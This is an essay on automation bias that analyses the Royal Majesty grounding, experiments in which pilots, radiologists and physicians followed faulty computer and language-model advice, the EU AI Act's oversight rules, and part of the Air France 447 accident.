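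Professionals do seem able to use the relief well in at least some settings. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, tested experienced railway signallers in a simulation of their own work. As automation increased, the signallers reported less workload, both in normal running and during disruption, and at the highest level their performance varied least from one person to another. The automation kept working while the trains were disrupted, so this is good evidence that automation helps people deal with trouble on the railway, but it doesn't show what the signallers would do if the automation caused the trouble.

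Laboratory experiments could also make people look worse than they are. In most of them the machine fails at random, so participants can learn only how often it fails. In real work, failures tend to have causes, and an operator may learn that an aid is less reliable in heavy traffic or bad weather and watch it more closely then. Participants can't use that skill when failures are random.

But failures are also far more common in the laboratory than in real work, which probably makes people look better at catching them than they are. Participants in the 1993 experiment faced at least two failures every ten minutes. All four scenarios given to the nuclear crews involved a valve that stayed open, so by the second or third a crew had good reason to suspect the valves. Merlo and colleagues found in 2000 that people often miss the first failure of an automated aid and do better with later ones.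 A ship's officer or a pilot can go years without seeing a particular system fail. Only a few experiments have tested people on a single failure that they had no reason to expect.

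## The grounding of the Royal Majesty in 1995

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Its satellite receiver had stopped working properly about 33 hours earlier, and nobody on the bridge had noticed. Laboratory tests of monitoring often include several failures an hour, whereas this was a single failure in equipment that had worked well for three years.

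The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people aboard. It carried a GPS receiver, which calculates a position from satellite signals, and a Loran-C receiver, which used radio transmitters on land. Soon after departure the navigator compared the two and found their positions agreed to within about a mile. An autopilot then steered the ship along a programmed track, using the GPS positions to correct for wind and current.

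At 12:52 the satellite data stopped. It came back briefly at 13:09 and had stopped permanently by 13:12. Investigators found that the antenna cable on the roof of the bridge had separated from its connector. They could not establish why, but the cable ran unprotected across an area where people sometimes walked. Without satellite data, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. These estimates took no account of the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship to the west-southwest. The autopilot treated the estimates as satellite positions and steered to keep them on the planned track, while the ship drifted away from it.

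The ship struck Rose and Crown Shoal at 22:25 the next evening, and five tugs pulled it off almost 24 hours later. Nobody was hurt. The grounding deformed the bottom of the hull without piercing it, and the NTSB put the cost at about $2 million in structural damage and $5 million in lost revenue.

### Checks that shared a source

The receiver signaled its failure in four ways. It chirped for about a second, showed the letters DR and SOL on its screen, marked its position data as invalid, and closed an electrical switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read the "invalid" mark because its designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had programmed it to keep sending positions estimated by dead reckoning, marked as invalid.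 The industry standard had no agreed way to indicate dead reckoning, so each company had made its own assumption. None of the operators noticed the receiver's signals, which made this a silent failure.

The autopilot had an alarm for bad positions. It kept its own dead-reckoned estimate and compared this with the position from the receiver:

alarm if |(true position + receiver's error) − (true position + autopilot's error)| > 200 metres

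The alarm compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's, so the true position cancelled out and the alarm responded only to a difference between their errors. That worked while the receiver used satellites, because the two devices' errors had different causes. Once the cable had come loose, both devices calculated the ship's position from the same compass and speed log. Their errors were practically identical, so the difference stayed near zero whether the ship was 100 metres or 17 miles off its track.

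Several other checks had the same weakness:

| Check | Where its position came from | Could it reveal the drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for leaving the planned track | GPS receiver | No |
| Hourly positions plotted on the paper chart | GPS receiver | No |
| Map overlaid on the radar screen | GPS receiver | No |
| Loran-C | Radio transmitters on land | Yes |
| Depth sounder | The sea floor | Yes, in shallow water |
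| Buoys, lights and radar echoes of land | Direct observation | Yes |

The master required the hourly plots, apparently as a check on the automation. They agreed with the radar map every time, which made the officers more confident but gave them no new information.

A navigator who works by hand makes errors all the time, such as misreading a bearing or drawing a line slightly wrong. But each new fix starts from fresh observations, so an old error does not carry over into it. The *Royal Majesty* drifted about half a mile an hour. A navigator who took a fix accurate to one mile every four hours would never have been more than about three miles out in that drift. On the *Royal Majesty* nothing reset the error, so it grew with the number of hours, *t*:

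error ≈ 0.5 × *t* nautical miles

Navigators without satellites also relied on dead reckoning, sometimes for long stretches under cloud, and could arrive well off course. But they knew their position was an estimate, and they used the first buoy or light to find out where they were.

### The missed chances

The first chance to notice the failure was the receiver's chirp, which was about as loud as a wristwatch alarm. The receiver stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, retell the accident from the crew's point of view and suggest that the bustle of departure drowned out the sound. The timing weakens that suggestion, since the harbour pilot had left at about 12:30 and the lasting failure came some 40 minutes later. Even on a quiet bridge, though, an officer at the console could easily have missed the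 chirp because of how the receiver was designed and installed.

The letters stayed on the screen for the rest of the voyage. The officers knew what they meant and read positions from the same screen about once an hour, perhaps 30 times in all, yet they testified that they never saw the letters. The letters were about one-sixth the size of the position figures. Lützhöft and Dekker distinguish data that is available from data that people can observe, and an officer who goes to a screen to copy down two numbers may well see only those numbers. The NTSB adds that the letters had often appeared during brief losses of signal, so the officers may have learned to ignore them. The design was poor, but three people missing the letters over perhaps 30 readings also points to a failure of attention. A recorder at the back of the bridge, fed by the same receiver, was logging courses of 197° and 0° while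 the ship was steering about 336°.

The Loran-C receiver was located close to the GPS receiver. For the first hour or two, the normal disagreement between the systems, up to a mile near Bermuda, would have hidden the drift. If the drift was steady, the gap had reached about 12 miles by the following noon. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to accept, because the gap should have been at least 14 miles by then and the Loran-C was working correctly at the site of the grounding. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. Lützhöft and Dekker reply that comparing two sets of coordinates without plotting them takes real effort. This is true of small differences, but 14 miles to the west is more than 18 minutes of longitude at that latitude, and a navigator who looked should have seen it. The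 fault was mainly procedural, since neither the master nor the company required a comparison with a second source.

At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo where and when he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, about 15 miles west-southwest of the right one. The ship had by then drifted about that far in roughly that direction, which would explain the match. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy. When the master asked, he reported that the ship had passed it and did not mention that he had identified it only by radar. This was a lapse in procedure, since the ship's written guide required officers to identify such marks positively, but it was also very bad luck that another buoy lay where it did.

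The second officer took over at 20:00. The lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket and not normally visible from the traffic lanes. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing, so the failure lay in his attention or judgement, not with the lookouts. He had set his radar to a six-mile range, and the NTSB found that a 12-mile range would have shown him the island. Lützhöft and Dekker point out that officers normally shorten the range near a coast to see nearby dangers more clearly. The crews of two fishing boats also noticed a cruise ship in the wrong place and tried to call it by radio, but they did not know its name, and the NTSB thought it reasonable that he did not respond.

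The second officer never saw the second buoy, but both times the master asked about it, he said he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which people follow a machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they follow it despite knowing of such evidence. Ignoring the Loran-C fits the weak form, while dismissing the missing buoy was a commission error closer to the strong form. The false report also broke the rule that officers must call the master when a mark fails to appear.

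The alarm on the depth sounder could have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding. Officers normally set it to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but it was still at zero, the setting for harbour. Apparently somebody forgot to change it after leaving port, an ordinary slip that a checklist is meant to catch.

Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and again the second officer took no action. At 22:20 the ship veered sharply and he switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered the rudder hard to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. The crew began to take over from the automation when the ship veered, five minutes before it grounded, whereas on Air France flight 447 alarms marked the start of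 the takeover.

In a Marine Link column, Dennis Bryant cites the accident as an example of automation causing some mariners to lose basic skills. The evidence for deskilling is thin. Nobody tested the officers' navigation, and the second officer, who missed the most chances, had joined only on 1 May. This was his first ship with an integrated bridge, which brings navigation displays and controls together at one console. Six weeks is a short time to lose the skill of finding buoys, and he testified that he had found them by eye and by radar on earlier trips through the lanes. The chief officer had spent 30 of the previous 36 months aboard, so some loss of skill is more plausible in his case. But checking a second receiver takes little skill, and the officers had stopped doing it routinely.

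### Losing track of the mode

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* made a mode error by leaving the autopilot in its navigation mode, which was appropriate only when satellite positions were available. Mode errors usually involve a wrong input instead.

In earlier months, when weak signals made the radar map jump about and set off the position alarm, the officers would switch the autopilot to a simpler course mode until the signal returned. They did this to steady the map, but course mode also corrected for drift, using the sideways speed measured by the ship's log. The company had moved the antenna in February 1995 to fix the problem. This time the map stayed steady and the alarm did not sound, so the officers had no reason to think they needed to switch modes.

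Lützhöft and Dekker explain this with the work of Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how airline pilots lose track of modes. Simpler machines change state only when someone tells them to, but newer ones also respond to events around them, so the operator has to follow, and preferably predict, changes that nobody ordered. Sarter and Woods found that operators are more likely to be surprised when a machine acts without an immediate instruction, when they don't fully understand how it behaves in different situations, and when it gives weak feedback.

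All three conditions were present. The cruise line had set the receiver to switch to dead reckoning automatically. The officers had learned the system on the job, in a month or less, because the company had not bought the classroom and simulator courses that STN Atlas offered. The NTSB reports that the officers understood the letters on the screen, but elsewhere it cites their lack of knowledge of the dead-reckoning mode. Both could be true if they knew what the mode was but not that the autopilot would keep steering by it without a warning. As for feedback, the main console looked the same before and after the switch to dead reckoning.

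In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), Dekker and Woods describe the general danger as a machine that acts correctly for the situation in its model when the real situation is different. The autopilot did this when it kept the ship on course in its model while the real ship was off course. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) adds that people who supervise a silent machine cannot tell when to step in. More practice at steering by hand would not have solved this problem for the officers.

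### Whether over-reliance explains it

The NTSB named four probable causes: the officers' "overreliance" on the automated features of the bridge, the cruise line's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. Inadequate international standards for training and equipment contributed.

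Lützhöft and Dekker object that the report cites research on how equipment shapes behaviour but then resorts to the idea that people should have tried harder. They ask instead why each action made sense to the officers when they took it. The ship had kept its speed and heading, the map was steady and senior colleagues seemed satisfied. "Over-reliance" is a judgement made after the receiver failed. If the cable had held, the same watchkeeping would probably have brought the ship safely to Boston, and nobody would have investigated it.

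But the word is meaningful here, because seafaring has a standard for how much to check. Navigators should not depend on a single source of position, and the officers had a second source that took almost no effort to consult. By that standard, they relied on the GPS too much. This doesn't explain why three officers and an experienced master all did so. The ship's equipment, training and routine explain it better.

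The NTSB covered those too, and wrote that the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had been properly integrated with its operators. So it is unfair to say the report relied chiefly on the officers' motivation. Lützhöft and Dekker's account is least convincing on the second buoy. They suggest that, to the second officer, reporting the buoy may have meant reporting that the ship had passed the buoy's position. That may explain his confidence, but the master had asked whether he had *seen* it.

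### Changes after the accident

In August 1995 the NTSB urged shipping organisations and manufacturers to look for similar hidden failures. STN Atlas warned its customers, updated the way its systems read position data and took steps to exclude receivers capable of dead reckoning from those systems. In 1997 the NTSB called for an explicit code for dead-reckoned positions, alarms that continue until somebody silences them, formal training, and systems that compare independent receivers. An international standard for integrated bridges was then in draft.

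Groundings remain a critical safety concern despite advances in bridge automation, according to *Human Machine Interaction Failure Modes in Maritime Grounding Accidents* (Kaci and Sharma, 2026). One remedy, a second satellite receiver, would have exposed the loose cable on the *Royal Majesty*, but two receivers that use the same satellites can still be wrong at the same time. A depth sounder or a lookout can catch that kind of fault if the officer on watch acts on the warning.

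## When a computer aid gives wrong advice

Nobody knows whether the officers of the *Royal Majesty* would have searched harder for the buoys without a satellite receiver. Researchers can test this kind of question in a laboratory by giving half the participants a computer aid and having the rest do the same job without one. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes their study as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid.

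### Students with a fallible aid

The participants were 80 students using a simplified cockpit simulation on a personal computer. Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA. Each student kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Over eight flights of about eight minutes each, 100 events required a response. Half the students also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The other half had the same gauges and map but no aid.

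The aid handled 88 of the events correctly. It failed to announce six, and for another six it gave a direction that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong direction, students followed it 65% of the time. Only one student never followed a wrong direction, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

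The students had learned the task that day, so they had no old skill to lose. Nor was the task too hard, since the unaided group noticed nearly all of the same events. But the aided group still did better overall:

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong direction | 2.1 | about 6 |
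| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped its users on about 11 events and hurt them on about 6. Skitka does not report the second figure, but it follows from the others. A student who had followed the aid without ever looking at a gauge would have scored 88. The real students, who had perfect instruments, did less than one event better. They caught some of the aid's errors but failed to respond correctly to about five events that the aid had handled correctly.

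These students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who said that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. They answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves. Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that people make less effort when they share a job with a computer, much as they do when they share it with other people.

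### Pilots and a false fire warning

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew modern airliners with computerised displays. According to Aviation Today, the alerting system gave a false engine-fire warning during simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

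Some pilots justified the shutdown by recalling other signs of fire that had never appeared. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this phantom memory and thinks experience may encourage it, because experienced pilots expect certain signs to accompany a fire. People may follow a wrong warning because they never looked at the other instruments, looked but discounted them, or looked without taking them in. Even an honest pilot with a phantom memory cannot tell an investigator which of these happened.

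The experiment varied how accountable the pilots were, not whether they had the alerting system, so it cannot show how many would have shut down the engine without it. Aviation Today mentions a separate study with a closer comparison, in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, against 25% of pilots with paper checklists. In a later experiment that Mosier describes, pilots took longer and checked more when information conflicted. Under time pressure, their search was less thorough and their diagnoses were less accurate.

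### Radiologists and pathologists

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists in much the same way, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis. The radiologists read 50 mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, and rated each on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had made these up. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build the radiologists' confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

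| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right where the advice was wrong. The table overstates the harm because it compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping readers. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a product in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

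*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares wrong advice with no advice. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the AI's marks. The very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of change among the very experienced readers may be partly due to chance.

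A computer aid can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. These professionals made the same kind of omission error as the students. This was another small study with an unusually high proportion of AI errors.

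Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were harder to sway. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold only 67 times. Of those changes, 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one and 29 corrected a wrong one, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

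It is unclear how much of this is due to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally in both cases. The 1999 experiment shows that an aid can make people miss things, but it had no group that received the same prompts from a person. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be the ordinary difficulty of knowing when to take advice.

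### Faulty advice from language models

Some computer aids mark a spot on an image for a doctor to look at, but a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can offer a whole diagnosis in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

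Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of doctors did so, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

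The course did not fully protect these doctors from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether doctors do worse with a model that is wrong half the time than with no model.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. After each answer, they saw the response of CORA, a program that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

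CORA's citations helped physicians when its answer was right but hurt their decisions when it was wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. When physicians judged that none of the cited sources supported CORA, they kept their own answer 23 times out of 25. When they thought a source did support it, they kept their answer only 8 times out of 23. The citations were not assigned at random, so physicians who already had doubts may have been readier to see support in them. Even so, the loss of 15 right answers is a poor result for a feature meant to let physicians check the program.

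Doctors can also make mistakes by ignoring good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model on its own scored 92%. The trial did not establish why physicians using the model scored so far below the model alone. Possible reasons include poor prompting and attachment to a first impression.

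### Higher accuracy with new errors

Breast screening provides the best evidence on overall results. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI's risk score helped determine whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. Gommers and colleagues published the completed results in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Sánchez reports that false alarms were no more common with AI and that the reading workload fell by 44%.

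These percentages count a cancer as missed if it was found between one screening and the next. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening instead of 5.0. The number found between screenings fell much less, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found with AI would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers, so its evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers is stronger than its evidence that AI saves lives.

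It also does not contradict the experiments on wrong advice. Suppose 1,000 women have breast cancer, and an AI marks 900 of the cancers and misses the other 100. Without the AI, radiologists would find 669 of the marked cancers and 71 of the unmarked ones, or 740 in total. With it, they would find 765 of the marked cancers but only 39 of the unmarked ones, or 804 in total. They would find 64 more cancers overall but miss 32 that they would have found alone. The 71 and the 39 come from the detection rates in the eye-tracking experiment, and the other figures are invented.

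In this example the AI helps as long as it is right often enough. For each cancer it marks, the chance of detection rises by about 11 percentage points, and for each one it misses, the chance falls by 32. The two effects cancel out when

AI's error rate = gain when right / (gain when right + loss when wrong)

which here is 25%. An AI that missed more than a quarter of cancers would make these radiologists worse. The same calculation for the 1999 experiment gives a limit of about 20%, and the students' aid was wrong on 12% of events, which is why they came out ahead. The limit is only approximate, because people may become more careful with an aid that often fails.

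Chanda and colleagues' figures show the same thing in real decisions. In 171 cases the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and in 48 the reverse was true. Physicians accepted right advice and resisted wrong advice at about the same rate, around 64%. They gained mainly because CORA had many more chances to correct them than to mislead them.

A hospital that judges such an aid only by its overall results will approve of it, and usually it should. But the aid helps some patients and harms others. A woman whose cancer the radiologist missed because of the AI gets no benefit from the other cancers it helped to find. The hospital will also have trouble identifying her, because nobody records what the radiologist would have seen alone.

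### Remedies

Skitka tested several remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Students who learned that they *could* check the aid's directions followed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong ones. Those who learned that they *must* check followed 3.31, and those who heard about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59. Only the last group did significantly better, and it still followed more than 40% of the wrong directions. None of the training reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every direction had no effect on either kind of error, and neither did working in pairs.

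The "Verify" prompt appeared with both right and wrong directions, so it did not indicate which ones to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In their randomised trial, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was the average rating from three other language models. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

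This result is promising, and a hospital could apply it cheaply. But the traffic light is also advice from a machine, and it works only if the other models do not make the same mistake. Researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's answers, so the other models probably did not share them. Models trained on similar material could well share an error that one of them makes on its own, and a green light would then make that error more convincing. The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* failed in a similar way, because the two estimates it compared had the same source.

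Mosier and colleagues tested accountability as a remedy on their pilots and found that imposing it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more. If a hospital makes a doctor sign for every AI-assisted diagnosis, it will know who is responsible for an error, but the experiment gives no reason to expect fewer errors.

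*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some cases and reduced it where checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. Sánchez suggests that ease of checking may also explain why AI has helped more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has yet tested this. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in a few seconds, while checking a fluent argument for a rare disease takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis.

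Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* calls this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think, and reports that such steps reduce over-reliance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. The effect was especially strong when physicians saw a language model's explanation first.

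People who decide before seeing a computer's advice can still be misled by it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had all recorded an answer before they saw CORA's, yet they gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that it contradicted. But sticking to a first answer makes a doctor less accurate when the model is right more often than the doctor. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the doctor's. Neither arrangement clearly beat the AI on its own.

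The method still has advantages that the other remedies lack. A radiologist who searches the whole image before any marks appear cannot take a missing mark as a sign that nothing is there. The radiologist also practices working unaided on every case, and the hospital gets a record of unaided accuracy, which would reveal a decline in skill. However, the method takes time, because the aid cannot speed up the first reading. The method is also impractical where the aid has to work during the task, as when it marks growths on live video during a colonoscopy.

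### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices and software for hiring or for assessing credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. To address automation bias, the provider must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

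Making overseers aware of automation bias is a modest goal, given the experiments. Teaching students about the bias reduced their commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions, but did not reduce their omission errors. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course and still followed planted errors. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many of a system's errors its overseers must catch, and it does not require them to decide before they see the output. A company could perhaps satisfy the wording on automation bias with a training module and a notice on the screen. The general requirement for effective oversight is stronger, and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that overseers catch errors in practice.

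Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have verified it separately. Separate checks are important. Adding a second student did not help in Skitka's experiment, but the pair shared one screen and one aid.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Software that reads mammograms will usually belong to the second group. Until then, European hospitals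 must rely on medical-device law and their own procedures to guard against automation bias.

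## Air France flight 447

The computer aids in these experiments kept working, and people only had to decide whether to trust them. Taking over when automation stops is more demanding. On 1 June 2009 the autopilot of an Air France Airbus A330 disconnected over the Atlantic, at night and among storm clouds, leaving two copilots to fly by hand. Less than four and a half minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

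*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, only partly supports the often-cited claim that the crash proves automation has made pilots forget how to fly. Salvage crews raised the flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres almost two years after the crash, so the investigators could follow the pilots' actions second by second.

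### Ice in the speed probes

An aircraft works out its speed from two pressures. A *Pitot probe*, a small tube facing forwards, measures total pressure, which includes the push of the oncoming air. Other sensors measure static pressure, the pressure of the surrounding air alone. At low speeds the relation is roughly

speed = √(2 × (total pressure − static pressure) / air density)

and at an airliner's speed the computers also allow for the compression of the air. If something blocks the tube, the total pressure reading drops towards the static one, and the calculated speed falls although the aircraft has not slowed down.

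The A330 has three Pitot probes with heaters and drains. High in a storm cloud, ice crystals can enter a probe faster than the heater can melt them, though the blockage usually clears within a minute or two. In a BEA example, a blockage would make the airspeed reading of an aircraft flying at 272 knots drop to 97 knots, and its altitude reading drop by about 300 feet.

The flight computers normally use the middle of the three airspeed readings. If one strays too far from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two, but if those also differ too much, the computers can't determine which is right. The probes on flight 447 iced up at slightly different moments. Within about two seconds the readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm. The automatic thrust control disconnected a few seconds later.

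On Flight 447, the comparison of speed readings detected the fault, whereas the comparison of two positions on the *Royal Majesty* had missed it. Nobody in the cockpit could miss the alarm. But the three probes were poor backups for one another because they were similar and in the same cloud, and no message on the displays identified the speed readings as the problem.

The pilots also lost their protection against a *stall*. A wing produces more lift as it meets the air at a steeper angle, called the angle of attack, but beyond a certain angle lift falls and the wing stalls. In the A330's normal mode, the computers keep the angle below that limit even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. When the speeds disagreed, the computers switched to alternate law, a mode in which a pilot can stall the aircraft. The only safeguard left was a warning, in which a synthetic voice repeats "stall", followed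 by a cricket sound. In cruise, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers this warning.

### From disconnection to impact

The captain had left the cockpit to rest eight minutes earlier. The copilot in the right-hand seat, aged 32 with 2,936 flying hours, was the flying pilot. The copilot in the left-hand seat, aged 37 with 6,547 hours, was monitoring.

| Time since disconnection | Altitude in feet | Pilots' actions | Stall warning |
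|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 35,000 | The flying pilot takes control and pulls the stick back and to the left | Sounds twice within eight seconds, very briefly |
| 0:11 | Climbing | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" | Off |
| About 0:25 | About 37,000 | The monitoring pilot asks him to descend; he lowers the nose, but not enough to stop the climb | Off |
| 0:46 | 37,500 | The flying pilot applies full thrust and pulls back | Starts and keeps sounding |
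| About 1:00 | 38,000, the highest point | He continues to pull back | On |
| 1:37 | 35,000, falling at 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns | Stops after 54 seconds |
| About 2:10 | Below 31,500 | The flying pilot pushes the stick forward | Returns |
| 3:27 | About 10,000 | Soon afterwards both copilots move their sticks at once | On and off |
| 4:23 | Impact | The nose is still 16 degrees up | |

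The climb caused the stall. An aircraft that climbs faster than its engines can sustain loses speed as it gains height. Without drag, ½*v*² + *gh* stays constant, where *v* is speed, *h* is height and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. By that formula, an airliner flying at 460 knots loses about 80 knots in a climb of 3,000 feet. A slower wing needs a larger angle of attack to support the same weight, and this wing soon reached the angle at which it stalls.

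The automation also left the aircraft with too little thrust. The aircraft had been slowing down for turbulence, and when the automatic thrust control disconnected, the engines stayed at 84% of their rated fan speed, below the 95% needed for level flight. The flying pilot corrected this about 18 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when he was already climbing steeply.

The BEA simulated the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs. The aircraft slowly rolled to one side, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed. The ice that started the emergency made the left-hand speed display wrong for only 29 seconds. All three speeds agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was near its highest point and had not yet begun to fall.

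### The warning that stopped

Ice had interfered with the stall warning from the beginning. The angle that triggers the warning depends on speed, and falsely low speed readings raised it to about 10 degrees, so the first warning lasted one second instead of about five. The monitoring pilot asked, "what is that?" A warning that stops so quickly is easy to dismiss as another false signal.

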